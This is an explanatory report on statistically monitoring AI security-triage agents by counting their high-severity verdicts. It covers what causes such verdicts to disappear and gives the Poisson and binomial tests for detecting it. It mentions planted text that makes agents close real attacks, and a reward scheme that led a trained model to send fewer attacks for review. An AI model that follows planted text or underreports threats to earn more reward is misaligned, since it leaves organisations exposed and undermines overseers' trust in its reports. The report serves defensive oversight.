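# Statistical Monitoring of AI Agents' Outputs: Detecting an Implausible Absence of High-Severity Alerts

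## How AI agents triage security alerts, and why their outputs are counted

Statistical monitoring of an AI agent's outputs means counting what the agent reports over time and comparing the count with what would be expected from its past record. This matters in computer security because AI agents now read the warnings that security software produces, and in some organisations they close many of them before any human looks. If an agent stops reporting serious attacks, there may have been few to report, or the agent may have stopped working properly. A faulty agent's individual reports can still look reasonable, so the failure may be detectable only from the count over time.

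### Alerts, severity and triage

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team and systems that watch an organisation's logs and alerts for attacks. Logs are the records that computers, mail servers and firewalls keep of what happens on them. Detection tools check these logs against rules. When an event matches a rule, a tool raises an alert, which is a short record of what matched, where and when.

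Most rules are broad. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed four days of recorded network activity through a detection tool and sampled 1,247 alerts. Of these, 433 recorded only a successful login to a mail server, and 25 recorded a virus scanner updating its database. Many alerts are "benign triggers", the paper's term for cases where the rule correctly matched a suspicious pattern but the activity was legitimate in that organisation. A typical example is a backup job that triggers the same rule every night. Nobody can safely dismiss such an alert without knowing something about the local network.

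Each alert arrives with its first severity label, the source severity, which the tool assigns. Wazuh, a widely used security monitoring platform, grades its rules from 0 to 16, and Wazuh's *Rules classification* defines each level. Level 3 covers successful logins and other authorised events, level 5 a mistyped password, level 12 events of high importance, and level 15 a severe attack with no chance of a false positive. Level 10 includes several wrong passwords in a row, which may indicate an attack or a user who has forgotten their credentials. The label doesn't distinguish between the two, because whoever wrote the rule chose its level before the event took place.

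During triage, an analyst, or now an AI agent, investigates the circumstances of an alert and either closes it or escalates it for deeper investigation. A needless escalation wastes an analyst's time, but a mistaken closure lets an attack continue. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may get no further review.

Security teams face pressure to automate triage because they receive so many alerts. *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* (SANS Institute, 2026), a vendor-sponsored paper, calculates that an organisation with 4,500 alerts a day would need nearly 94 full-time analysts, working without breaks, to spend ten minutes on each alert. A thorough investigation usually takes longer. *State of AI in the SOC 2026* (Kohgadai, 2026) reports a median of about 45 minutes, from a survey commissioned by the security company Prophet Security.

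### What a triage agent receives and returns

A triage agent is an AI agent that investigates each incoming alert and decides whether to close it or pass it to a human analyst. One well-documented example is Mobius, an add-on to the Wazuh platform. Wazuh says in *What is Mobius?* that it does the work of a level-1 analyst, the most junior tier in a SOC, on every alert, around the clock.

About once a minute Mobius fetches the latest alerts, drops duplicates and known noise, and hands the rest to a large language model, the kind of AI system that also runs chatbots. Along with the alert the model receives passages from a library of security playbooks (written procedures for handling particular kinds of event) and whatever notes the customer has supplied about its own network. According to Wazuh's *Alert triage*, the model returns four things for each alert:

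- a decision to escalate or suppress, with the reasoning behind it;
- a risk score, which serves as the agent's own estimate of severity;
- labels from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of the techniques that attackers use;
- a written rationale that an analyst can audit.

Wazuh uses the word "verdict" only for the first item, but a broader definition is more useful for counting. In this report, a verdict is the agent's whole output on one alert, including its severity label and its decision to close or escalate. A high-severity verdict is one in the agent's top severity class. The agent's severity label can differ from the source's, and it should when the circumstances warrant it, because the purpose of triage is to correct the source's label.

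Some alerts never reach the model. Wazuh's *Known behavior rules* describes two ways a customer can mark a pattern as known behaviour. A hard rule closes every matching alert before the model runs, while a soft rule adds the customer's explanation to the model's input and leaves the decision open. Microsoft's comparable agent for phishing, cloud and identity alerts classifies each alert as malicious or a false alarm and resolves the false alarms itself. It does not triage alerts that are already resolved, so Microsoft tells customers to switch off any tuning rule that would resolve them first. In both products, the number of verdicts therefore depends partly on settings outside the model.

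Mobius groups related escalations into incidents and runs a second, deeper automated investigation on them. Human analysts mostly see the incidents. According to Wazuh's *Workflows & reports*, a typical mid-size customer has roughly 10,000 alerts a day after duplicates are removed. The agent escalates about 10 to 50 of these, which produce about 1 to 5 incidents. Serious outputs are therefore at most about half a per cent of the traffic, and the agent closes the rest.

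### How many agents are at work, and what they may close

It is hard to measure how many SOCs use triage agents, because most surveys come from companies that sell them. The most independent survey is the annual one by the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, although it too has sponsors. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) reports answers from 444 people who work in security monitoring. Of these, 36% have made AI or machine-learning tools a defined part of their SOC's operations, and another 43% use them outside any defined workflow. The question covers AI tools of every kind, so the share of SOCs that have made a triage agent a defined part of operations is probably below 36%.

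Most of the vendors' surveys report similar adoption rates. Kohgadai found that 40% of 250 respondents run AI in their SOC and that another 56% are evaluating or piloting it. Kelly (2026), in *Security leaders are embracing AI in the SOC*, reports a survey by the vendor Dropzone AI in which 39% had the technology in full production and 39% used it for autonomous investigations. In a survey of 534 security and IT leaders by the vendor Strike48, a much higher 74% said they had deployed agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Most SecOps Leaders Are Changing the L1 Role as Agent Use Grows*. The magazine compares this with 36% in May, but the May figure, from Strike48's *Mind the Trust Gap* (2026), is based on only 100 respondents and covers agents in production for a single use case, so the two figures don't show that adoption doubled in half a year. Adoption has still grown quickly, since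 the research firm Gartner put it in single digits in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Gartner* (2026).

For monitoring, how much authority the agents have matters more than how many there are. Kohgadai reports that 57% of teams that use AI require a human to review every verdict before the alert closes. The other 43% do not report such a rule, and some of their alerts presumably close without a human reading them. Forty per cent of teams have senior analysts spot-check a sample, 19% rely on the vendor's accuracy figures, and 5% have no formal process (respondents could evidently give several answers). None of the teams gives the AI full, unsupervised autonomy. In the later Strike48 survey, 30% of teams claimed to give their agents "high or full" autonomy, a looser category, while 47% had humans execute or approve the actions.

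Companies that run security for others have gone further. Sophos (2026) says that AI closed 52% of the cases in its managed service with no human intervention, within limits that its analysts set. The service has 40,000 customers, so one provider's agent can stop raising alerts for thousands of organisations at once. The 52% figure is the company's own and counts cases rather than single alerts, but it suggests that unreviewed closure may be more important than the surveys of in-house teams imply.

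Gartner calls an arrangement "human in the loop" when a person approves each action, and "human on the loop" when a person supervises the system as a whole. Sophos uses both, and applies the second to high-volume, well-bounded work. A supervisor on the loop does not read every verdict, so they need another way to notice when the verdicts have gone wrong.

### Checking one verdict and checking many

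The obvious check is whether a single verdict is right. Good products make this easy. The Mobius console shows the decision, risk score and rationale for every alert. Wazuh's *Alerts & incidents* recommends spot-checking verdicts while a team decides how much to trust the automation. A careful reviewer can also rerun the agent's searches.

An agent can wrongly label an alert benign and still give a convincing explanation. Suppose it closes an alert about an unusual login, noting that the account belongs to a sales representative who travels, that the device is familiar, and that a search for further suspicious activity found nothing. All three statements may be true even if the laptop was stolen. The third looks like evidence but is the weakest, because the search may have covered the wrong place or the wrong hours. Tsegai and colleagues tested five common agent designs and found that each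 missed at least 40% of the attack-related alerts in their test. They observed that the agents often treated an empty search result as a reason to close an alert.

Human reviewers do not reliably catch such errors, and the agent's opinion may even make reviewers worse at catching them. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск*, a Russian trade-press article on AI investigators in monitoring centres, Antipov (2026) reports that analysts whom an AI had told "safe" missed three times as many attacks as analysts who worked without the hint. The figure is second-hand and deserves some caution, but the direction is plausible. In discussing a survey, Crowley describes a similar risk of "confident, well-formatted output that no one has the expertise to challenge", and expects that no one will know when AI performs badly.

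The alternative is to check the outputs as a population, by counting how many verdicts of each kind the agent has produced. This check ignores the content of each verdict, so a persuasive rationale doesn't affect the result. When serious verdicts are rare, even a hundred "benign" verdicts in a row are unremarkable. But if an agent has reported a serious alert almost every day for months, three days without one may be close to impossible, even if each closure looks sensible.

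A low count of high-severity alerts does not prove that any verdict was wrong, because attackers and software both have quiet periods. If a verdict was wrong, the count does not identify which one. A single missed attack also won't make an otherwise normal count look unusual. Only reading individual verdicts can find that kind of error, so a SOC needs to both count verdicts and read them.

### An invented example, and the terms for measuring it

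The following example is invented, with round numbers, so that different methods can be applied to the same case. A triage agent handles 500 alerts a day. Over 90 days of normal operation, it gives 180 high-severity verdicts, an average of 2 a day, or 0.4% of all alerts. Then it gives none for three days, while alerts still arrive at 500 a day.

| | 90 normal days | 3 silent days |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts handled | 45,000 | 1,500 |
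| High-severity verdicts | 180 | 0 |
| High-severity verdicts per day | 2 | 0 |
| Share of all alerts | 0.4% | 0% |

The numbers are realistic enough. Published alert volumes vary greatly, probably in part because tools differ in what they count as an alert, but 27% of the organisations in Kohgadai's survey receive 500 or more a day. A share of 0.4% is also within the range Wazuh gives for escalations.

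The *base rate* is the share of alerts that come from attacks. Nobody knows it exactly, because that would require a correct answer for every alert. The *baseline* is the rate or mix of outputs to expect when the agent and its inputs work normally. A SOC can measure it, and in the example it is 2 high-severity verdicts a day. The two numbers can differ, since an agent that has always missed half the attacks still has a baseline. A monitor that compares the agent with its own past will not detect that weakness.

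Because serious alerts are rare, the usual quality measures barely change when these alerts disappear from an agent's output. An agent that stops giving high-severity verdicts but is otherwise unchanged still decides as before on 498 of every 500 alerts. Many SOCs track how often the agent agrees with an experienced analyst, and in the example that score would fall by at most 0.4 percentage points, too little for anyone to notice. Spot checks are also unlikely to catch the problem: if the agent closes the two serious alerts that arrive each day, a reviewer who reads ten randomly chosen closures a day has about a 4% chance of seeing one on any given day.

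The count of high-severity verdicts, on the other hand, goes from an expected six to zero. The *window* is the stretch of time, or the number of alerts, over which the monitor counts: here three days, or 1,500 alerts. If serious verdicts arrive independently of one another and at a steady rate, a given three-day window comes up empty by chance about once in 400 times. (Real alerts tend to come in clusters, which makes such gaps more common than that.)

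A monitor of this kind can raise a *false alarm*, which is an alarm when nothing has changed, or it can respond too slowly to a real change. The time from the change to the alarm is the *detection delay*. An alarm concerns the agent, whereas an alert concerns the network. Reducing false alarms generally increases the detection delay, and vice versa. In the example, a rule that raised the alarm after any day without a high-severity verdict would react quickly, but such days occur by chance about once a week even when the agent is healthy, so analysts would soon start ignoring the alarms. A rule that waited for ten days in a row without one would almost never raise a false alarm, but by then a broken agent might have closed about twenty alerts of the kind it used to report.

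## Why high-severity verdicts stop appearing

A high-severity verdict depends on every step from the first log record to the agent's label. If any step fails, the count of these verdicts drops, and a count of zero doesn't show which step failed. But failures at different steps leave different traces elsewhere, which a SOC can use to tell a quiet week from a broken agent.

### A quiet period

The harmless explanation is that nothing serious happened. Attack alerts tend to start and stop together, because one campaign can set off many of them. In the four days of activity that Tsegai and colleagues replayed, 225 of the 1,247 sampled alerts belonged to an attack. Two stages of a single campaign produced 220 of these, 126 from guessing directory names on a web server and 94 from scanning a WordPress site for weaknesses.

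In a quiet period, the detection tools raise fewer severe alerts, so source severity falls along with the agent's. Both also fall when attackers switch to methods that the rules don't cover. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested a detection system on a simulated company network. The system caught 113 of 128 attacks of the types used to tune its rules, but only 14 of 81 attacks of other types. If both severities fall, few severe alerts reached the agent, but there may still have been attacks.

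### Missing and delayed logs

A rule can only match events that reach it. From 2 September 2024, a bug in the software that uploads Microsoft's internal logs left gaps in the records of several cloud services, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft lost some customers' cloud security logs*. The gaps affected sign-in logs from Entra, Microsoft's identity service, and security alerts in Sentinel, its monitoring platform. Microsoft detected the problem on 5 September but took two more weeks to introduce a partial workaround, and some of the data is unrecoverable. A check that only tested whether each source was still sending data could have missed the fault, because the logs were incomplete rather than absent.

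Short gaps are also easy to overlook. In February 2026, Google's security platform began rejecting some customers' uploads with a "too many requests" error code. Google (2026) explains that the collection software then dropped the logs instead of resending them. The first two episodes lasted about an hour each, on consecutive mornings. Customers could check whether they were affected by looking for that error code in their upload traffic.

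Logs can also arrive in a form that the rules can't use. A parser splits each raw log line into named fields, but different sources may use different names for the same field. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025) gives the example of "src_ip" and "sourceAddress". If an update changes a field's name, a rule that looks for the old name stops matching. The guidance warns that incomplete or inconsistent data can result in no alerts during a real incident.

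Such faults are common. Figures from the vendor CardinalOps, reported in Help Net Security's *Enterprise SIEMs miss 79% of known MITRE ATT&CK techniques*, suggest that 13% of detection rules can never fire because of problems such as misconfigured sources and missing fields. A rule that has never worked can't cause a sudden silence, because it contributes nothing to the baseline, but a rule that used to work can cause one if a parser update breaks it.

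Delayed alerts look the same as lost ones until the backlog clears. During an ingestion delay in July 2026, SentinelOne told customers to expect a surge of late alerts as its systems caught up (*Delayed Data Ingestion*, 2026). Kudelski Security's *Service Degradation Notice* (2026) describes a database fault at a company that runs security monitoring for others, after which staff replayed the blocked events and analysts reviewed them. That took less than a day, and a processing delay that Google (2026) reported in Europe lasted just over three hours. Delays like these could explain a few hours without alerts, but not three days.

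### Changed rules and deduplication

Serious alerts may depend on very few rules. In Tsegai and colleagues' sample, a single rule, which fires when a web server rejects a request, produced 187 of the 225 attack alerts. Disabling it would have removed 83% of the attack alerts without any change to the agent.

More often, someone narrows a rule to reduce false positives. Rules in Sigma, a common format for detection rules, can include lists of exclusions. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that adding an entry to such a list changes which records the rule matches but not the rule's structure, so a reviewer who checks only the structure won't notice. Many other edits have no effect on detection, and *Evolution of Log-Based Detection Rules in Public Repositories* (2026) had to develop a special representation of the rules to separate changes in behaviour from routine maintenance. A SOC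 investigating a silence therefore needs to know how each recent edit affected detection.

Software can also switch a rule off. Microsoft says that Sentinel disables a rule after repeated permanent failures, for instance because someone disconnected its data source, and adds "AUTO DISABLED" to its name. This is rare. Microsoft's *Monitor the health and audit the integrity of your analytics rules* describes two logs that Sentinel keeps only if the customer has already turned them on. The health log records how many events each run of a rule found and whether that number passed the rule's threshold. The audit log records who changed a rule and its settings before and after. A run that finds too few events still counts as a success, so a rule that searches half-empty logs can appear healthy unless someone checks the number of events.

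A deduplication filter sits between the rules and the agent. Suppose it drops repeats of the same alert within one minute, and someone extends that window to a day. A scan that used to produce hundreds of alerts for the agent now produces a handful. The rules still fire as before, so the SOC can see the change only if it counts alerts on both sides of the filter.

### Empty searches and failed tools

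Even if every alert arrives, the agent may close the ones that matter. Tsegai and colleagues built a benchmark, ALERT-BENCH, to measure how often this happens. An agent receives one alert and can search the replayed logs for related activity, such as other alerts from the same machine. It then escalates or dismisses the alert, and the benchmark compares the decision with a hidden label. The team compared five approaches, all using GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025:

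- *Direct-Prompt* makes up to three searches and decides.
- *ReAct* makes up to five searches, and each result guides the next.
- *Self-Consistency* runs ReAct three times and takes a majority vote.
- *Self-Refine* reviews its first decision and may revise it.
- *Chain-of-Verification* generates checking questions, answers them, and may then revise its decision.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest approach, did best, missing 40.4% of the attack alerts. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text and missed 70.2%. Reviewing decisions introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine corrected 16 and introduced 79, and Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and introduced 132. Most of the missed attacks were possible to catch, since 199 of the 225 attack alerts were escalated by at least one approach.

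An agent could suddenly stop giving high-severity verdicts if its searches stopped returning records. A steady miss rate would not cause such a drop, because it is already part of the baseline. When none of their searches returned a record, four of the five approaches dismissed at least 88% of attack alerts. ReAct dismissed 98.6% in that situation, against 30.3% when at least one search returned a record. Direct-Prompt, the fifth approach, still dismissed 80.0% when its searches found nothing, against 27.6% when at least one found a record.

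An empty search was very poor evidence that an alert was harmless. Across all five approaches, 1,148 investigations ended in dismissal without finding any records, and 211 of them (18.4%) concerned an attack. Attack alerts made up 18.0% of the whole sample, so an alert dismissed this way was about as likely to belong to an attack as one picked at random.

A logging gap can stop an agent from giving high-severity verdicts even on alerts that still arrive. Suppose that sign-in logs stop arriving while the mail filter and firewall continue to raise alerts. Rules that read sign-in logs stop firing, so the SOC no longer sees suspicious logins. But the agent may also look up sign-ins when it investigates the mail and firewall alerts. It now finds nothing and closes those alerts. If the agent in the invented example behaved like ReAct, and its searches went from always finding something to never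 finding anything, its high-severity verdicts would fall from two a day to about one every 25 days.

This calculation assumes that the empty searches caused the dismissals, which the study doesn't prove. The researchers didn't test the effect of removing logs, and attacks that leave few records may be harder to recognise anyway. As a control, Tsegai and colleagues note that empty searches changed the dismissal rate for benign alerts by at most 2.8 percentage points. This control is weak because the agents dismissed almost all benign alerts regardless, so the rate had little room to rise. A comparison of two approaches is more convincing. On 120 attack alerts where both found records, Direct-Prompt escalated 85 and ReAct escalated 79. ReAct did worse overall partly because its searches came back empty much more often.

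A failed tool can have the same effect as a logging gap. If the agent's password for the log database expires, or its queries use a field name that the parser no longer produces, the agent may receive no results and continue working. ALERT-BENCH records rejected queries separately from successful queries that found no match. A SOC should do the same, because a rise in errors suggests a problem with the tools, while a rise in empty results without errors suggests a problem with the logs or the queries.

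The team's redesign, AIDA, builds this distinction into the investigation. A Strategist plans the searches and proposes a verdict, and an Executor runs them and marks each as successful, empty or failed. An Adversary then challenges the proposal without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a Judge decides or asks for more evidence. The Judge can close an alert only with positive evidence that the activity was harmless, or after a sufficiently complete investigation. AIDA missed 3.1% of the attack alerts. It escalated 18.4% of all alerts, compared with 8.5 to 14.0% for the other approaches. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

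Most of the improvement probably came from the Strategist. In a test on 300 of the alerts, it caught 92.6% of attacks on its own, the same as the full system, and the other roles mainly reduced needless escalations. The Strategist is instructed that wrongly dismissing an alert is worse than needlessly escalating it, and that finding no related events doesn't make an alert benign. These instructions may matter more than the debate between the agents.

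The benchmark is also easier than it looks, because two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones. A filter that escalated only alerts from these two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no needless escalations, which is better than AIDA. Such a filter would be useless in most real networks, where harmless mistakes set off the same rules, so the 3.1% may not carry over to those networks either. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts in a second recorded scenario with more varied attacks, but that is a small sample.

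### Limits on what the agent may close

ALERT-BENCH counts individual alerts. Canale counted whole attacks instead, because an attack that sets off three alerts still reaches an analyst if the agent escalates one of them. Canale's study is a single-author preprint, and its main results come from a simulated network of 200 people, modelled on Google's published descriptions of its infrastructure.

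In one experiment, earlier stages of the system had detected 39 attacks and raised about 33 false positives a day. A language model then reviewed the alerts and could close any that it classified as benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.7. Two versions of Google's Gemini each removed about 90% of the false positives, but one also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks (31%), and the other did so for 17 (44%). A SOC that measured only the reduction in workload would not have noticed these missed attacks.

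Canale then tested a complete system with a fixed policy that the model could not override. Rare, severe signals and alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 went straight to analysts. The model could close other alerts only if it stated a confidence of at least 0.9. Over three simulated two-day periods, the system detected 127 attacks. The policy sent 102 of these straight to analysts, and the model erased none of the other 25. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. But in three new simulated periods, the model erased four attacks. The earlier result was not strong evidence of safety, because a model that erased 10% of such attacks would have about a 7% chance of erasing none of 25.

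The policy also helped less than it first appears to. According to Canale's own breakdown, its limits on closing alerts kept only four attacks from being missed in the first three periods. The earlier stages made a bigger difference by linking related events, which produced several alerts for each attack. The model closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but every one of those attacks had another alert that stayed open.

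A fixed policy makes it harder to detect that the model has stopped reporting serious alerts. If four-fifths of these alerts bypass the model, the total will fall by only a fifth when the model stops reporting entirely. In the invented example, the total would drop from 2 a day to 1.6, which nobody would notice in three days. A SOC with such a policy should count the model's own decisions separately.

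The exact percentages may not apply to real organisations. The simulated company suffered dozens of attacks a day. On real login records from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the study's systems found the simulated intruders only once without exceeding their limit on false positives. But the risk of a filter removing attacks along with the noise doesn't depend on the simulation.

Text that an attacker plants in the data the agent reads can also make it close more real attacks, as Canale found.

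### New models, prompts and severity scales

A new model can behave very differently than the old one, even with the same instructions. Tsegai and colleagues ran AIDA with five openly available models on 300 alerts, 54 of which belonged to an attack. Llama 3.1 8B caught 5 of the 54, and Gemma4 31B caught all of them. Size did not reliably predict detection, since Qwen3.5 9B caught 50 and the much larger GPT-OSS 120B caught only 33.

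The number of escalations may hardly change when this happens. The published precision and recall imply that Llama 3.1 8B escalated 48 alerts and Qwen3.5 9B escalated 51. A SOC that replaced Qwen with Llama would see nearly the same count, although almost all the escalations would be wrong. It would have to check which rules the escalated alerts came from to notice the problem.

Further training can also make a model send fewer attacks to review. Canale trained a small model by rewarding it for good decisions. The model earned 1 point for closing a false positive and lost 1 for closing an attack, while it earned half a point for sending an attack to review and nothing for sending a false positive. For an alert with probability *p* of being an attack, closing it earns 1 − 2*p* on average and reviewing it earns *p*/2. Closing therefore earns more on average whenever *p* is below 0.4, even though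 an analyst would want to see an alert with a one-in-three chance of being an attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of attack alerts of types it had not seen. Afterwards it closed between 43% and 86% of them, depending on the run. Canale suggests that the reward explains the increase but could not test this directly.

Changes to the prompt are harder to assess because neither study varied the wording on its own. The Strategist's results suggest that instructions about empty searches matter. Someone who shortens a long prompt to save money could easily delete them.

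A new severity scale can empty the top class even if the agent investigates as before. If an update raises the score needed for the top label from 80 to 90, alerts that score 85 move down a class. The total number of verdicts stays the same, and the class below grows by as much as the top class shrinks. Scores that cluster around one value make this worse. All of Canale's fine-tuned models stated a confidence of 0.9 on every answer, so a tiny change in a cut-off near 0.9 would have affected every alert.

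### Telling the causes apart

The most useful comparison is between the severity assigned by the detection tools and the severity assigned by the agent. If the tools raise as many severe alerts as usual and the agent rates none of them highly, the agent is probably the cause. If both fall, the cause is probably further upstream, or there is nothing severe to report. Severe alerts are such a small share of the total that the total would barely change if they disappeared, so a SOC needs separate counts for each source and rule.

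Timing helps too, because many of these faults begin with a change. The bug behind Microsoft's lost logs appeared when engineers rolled out a fix for a different bug, and Cybersecurity Dive reports that Microsoft dealt with it by rolling back a service change. A customer's own change records would have included neither event, so a SOC should also check its suppliers' notices, which may arrive late.

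The table lists the traces to expect from each cause, based on how the components work. Two causes can occur together, and the traces are not certain signs. For example, a quiet period and planted text may each occur without any recorded change, although planted test alerts can help show whether the agent still reports what it should.

| Cause | Input volume | Source-severity mix | Verdict mix | Tool errors and empty searches | Timing against change records |
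|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet period | Normal or slightly lower | Fewer severe alerts | Fewer high-severity verdicts, in line with the input | Normal | No match |
| Lost logs | Lower for one source | Fewer severe alerts if that source supplied them | May fall further than the input | More empty searches | Often matches a change, possibly a supplier's |
| Delayed logs | Dip, then surge | Returns to normal after the surge | Dip, then surge | Empty searches during the delay | Often matches a supplier's outage notice |
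| Failed parser | Logs arrive, but fewer alerts follow | Fewer severe alerts from one source | May fall further than the input | More empty searches, perhaps errors | Matches an update or a new log format |
| Changed rule | Lower for one rule | Sudden shift | Follows the input | Normal | Matches a rule edit or an automatic shutdown |
| Changed deduplication | Lower after the filter, normal before it | May shift after the filter | Follows the filtered input | Normal | Matches a settings change |
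| New model or prompt | Normal | Normal | Shifts, or stays similar while the wrong alerts are escalated | Number of searches may change | Matches a release, possibly a supplier's |
| New severity scale | Normal | Normal | Top class empties and a neighbouring class grows | Normal | Matches a settings change or release |
| Tool failure | Normal | Normal | More closures, especially where the agent relies on searches | More errors, or more empty searches if the tool hides them | May match an expired password or a changed connection |
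| Planted text | Normal | Normal | Fewer high-severity verdicts on the affected alerts | Often normal | No match |

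## Testing one window: empty counts and changed proportions

Before a SOC investigates a silence, it needs to know whether chance could easily explain it. The *zero test* calculates how probable an empty window is under the baseline, using only the normal rate of high-severity verdicts and the length of the window. An analyst can do it on a pocket calculator.

### The probability of an empty window

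Suppose that high-severity verdicts arrive independently of one another at a steady average of λ per day, and that the window lasts *T* days. Divide the window into *m* slices, each so short that it almost never contains more than one verdict. A slice contains a verdict with probability λ*T*/*m*, so it is empty with probability 1 − λ*T*/*m*. Since the slices are independent, the probability that all of them are empty is (1 − λ*T*/*m*)^*m*. As the slices get shorter and *m* grows, this approaches

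P(0) = e^(−λ*T*)

where e is about 2.718. This is the Poisson formula for a count of zero. Only the product λ*T*, the expected count, matters. Three days at 2 verdicts a day and six days at 1 a day are equally likely to be empty.

An analyst can also count alerts instead of days. If each of *n* alerts has a probability *p* of getting a high-severity verdict, the probability that none of them does is (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is the binomial formula. For small *p* the two formulas nearly agree, as they do in the running example, where λ is 2 a day and *p* is 0.4%:

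| Silent days | Alerts handled | Expected high-severity verdicts | Probability of none (Poisson) | Probability of none (binomial) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 2 | 0.135 | 0.135 |
| 2 | 1,000 | 4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 1,500 | 6 | 0.0025 | 0.0024 |
| 7 | 3,500 | 14 | 0.0000008 | 0.0000008 |

A week without any high-severity verdicts would occur by chance about 8 times in 10 million weeks.

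The formulas give different answers when the alert volume changes. Over a three-day holiday weekend, the agent might receive only 200 alerts a day, for a total of 600. The Poisson formula with a fixed rate of 2 a day still gives 0.0025, but the binomial formula gives 0.09 because there are fewer chances for a serious verdict. The binomial figure is better because it uses the number of alerts that actually arrived.

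These probabilities are *p-values*, meaning the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the baseline still holds. A p-value is not the probability that the agent is healthy, which also depends on how often agents fail. Before looking at the data, a SOC should choose a limit α at which it will act. A silence then triggers an alarm after ln(1/α)/λ days. In the example, that is 2.3 days for a limit of 1% and 3.5 days for a limit of 0.1%, so the three-day silence would trigger an alarm only under the 1% limit.

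An agent that normally gives one high-severity verdict every five days would have to be silent for 23 days to reach the 1% limit. The zero test is only useful for outputs that are reasonably frequent. (Like clusters of alerts, weekly cycles and an uncertain baseline can make empty windows more common than the formulas suggest.)

### Counts that are low but not zero

A faulty agent may still report a few serious alerts, for instance if it fails only on those that need one particular log source. The window is then not empty, and the zero test doesn't apply. The *lower-tail test* adds up the probabilities of every count from zero to the observed count *k*. If μ is the expected count,

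P(*X* ≤ *k*) = e^(−μ) × (1 + μ + μ²/2! + … + μ^*k*/*k*!)

When *k* is zero, only the 1 remains in the brackets, which gives the zero test again. If the SOC expects six high-severity verdicts in three days and sees one, the p-value is e^(−6) × 7, or 0.017.

| High-severity verdicts | P-value over three days (6 expected) | P-value over a week (14 expected) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0025 | 0.0000008 |
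| 1 or fewer | 0.017 | 0.00001 |
| 2 or fewer | 0.062 | 0.00009 |
| 3 or fewer | 0.151 | 0.0005 |
| 4 or fewer | 0.285 | 0.0018 |
| 5 or fewer | 0.446 | 0.0055 |

A SOC that checks once a week could raise an alarm when the agent gives five or fewer high-severity verdicts. A healthy agent would trigger this alarm about once in 180 weeks. If a fault makes the agent lose three-quarters of its high-severity verdicts, it will average 3.5 a week, and the rule will catch the fault in 86% of weeks. A rule that requires a week with no high-severity verdicts would catch it in only 3%. If the agent loses half of its high-severity verdicts, the five-or-fewer rule will catch the fault in about 30% of weeks.

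Figures like these should accompany any result of "no change". *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) argues this for tests of whether further training has altered a model's willingness to comply with harmful requests or accept human oversight. When Kaplan's method finds no change, it also gives the size of change it could have missed. The three-day zero test can miss a large change. An agent that has lost half its serious verdicts still averages three in three days, so the window is empty only 5% of the time.

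### The rule of three

An empty window also limits how high the current rate can be. The best-known version of this calculation comes from medicine, where doctors wanted to know how much risk remains when a treatment has harmed nobody yet. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*, 1983). In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the formula to surgeons who were claiming zero complication rates for keyhole operations.

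Under the *rule of three*, if an event has not occurred in *n* trials, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/*n*. This bound is the highest probability *p* at which *n* trials would still have a 5% chance of producing no events, so (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = −2.996. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for *n* above 30. At *n* = 30, the exact bound is 9.5%, compared with 10% from the rule.

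In the running example, the agent handled 1,500 alerts in the three silent days, so the upper bound is 3/1,500, or 0.2%. The baseline of 0.4% is outside the interval, so the rate seems to have fallen, as the zero test already suggested. But the agent may not have stopped giving high-severity verdicts altogether. It may still give them at half the normal rate and have given none in these three days by chance.

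Iwasaki and Yoshida (2005) state the rule more memorably. If an event has not occurred among *n* patients, three events among the next *n* are still quite possible. For a SOC, this means that the return of serious verdicts does not prove that the fault has gone. Three in the next three days would fit an agent that still misses half of what it used to report. The lower-tail test would not raise an alarm, because a count of three in three days has a p-value of 0.151.

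The bound becomes misleading if it is calculated separately for each type of alert and the results are added. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism. In the example, 300 of the 500 daily alerts come from endpoints (laptops, servers and other devices) and 200 from the mail system. Over three silent days, the bounds are 3/900 for endpoint alerts and 3/600 for email alerts, each of which allows one high-severity verdict a day. Together they allow two a day, exactly the normal rate, so the silence no longer looks unusual. The bound for all alerts together is one a day. The sum is higher because each separate bound assumes a worst case, and both are unlikely to be true at once.

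### Expected counts that depend on the inputs

The binomial formula accounts for the number of alerts but uses the same probability of a high-severity verdict for each one. Some types of alert get high-severity verdicts much more often than others, so the expected count should also depend on the mix of types. If *n*ᵢ alerts of type *i* arrive and a share *p*ᵢ of that type normally gets a high-severity verdict, the expected count is the sum of *n*ᵢ*p*ᵢ over all types.

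Suppose that 0.6% of endpoint alerts and 0.1% of email alerts normally get a high-severity verdict. The expected daily count is then 1.8 from the 300 endpoint alerts and 0.2 from the 200 email alerts, or 2 in total. If the endpoint feed fails, only the email alerts arrive, and the expected count falls to 0.2 a day, or 0.6 in three days. The probability that a healthy agent gives no high-severity verdicts in a three-day window is now e^(−0.6), or about 0.55.

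The SOC should run both versions of the test. With the usual rate of 2 a day, the p-value is 0.0025, so something has changed. With the count expected from the alerts that arrived, it is 0.55, so the missing alerts are enough to explain the zero count, and the fault lies in the feed. If both p-values were low, the agent would be the most likely cause. AWS's *AGENTOPS05-BP02 Monitor agent behavior patterns and detect anomalies* makes a related distinction between a change in the inputs and a change in how outputs depend on them, and warns that teams that confuse the two will fix the wrong thing.

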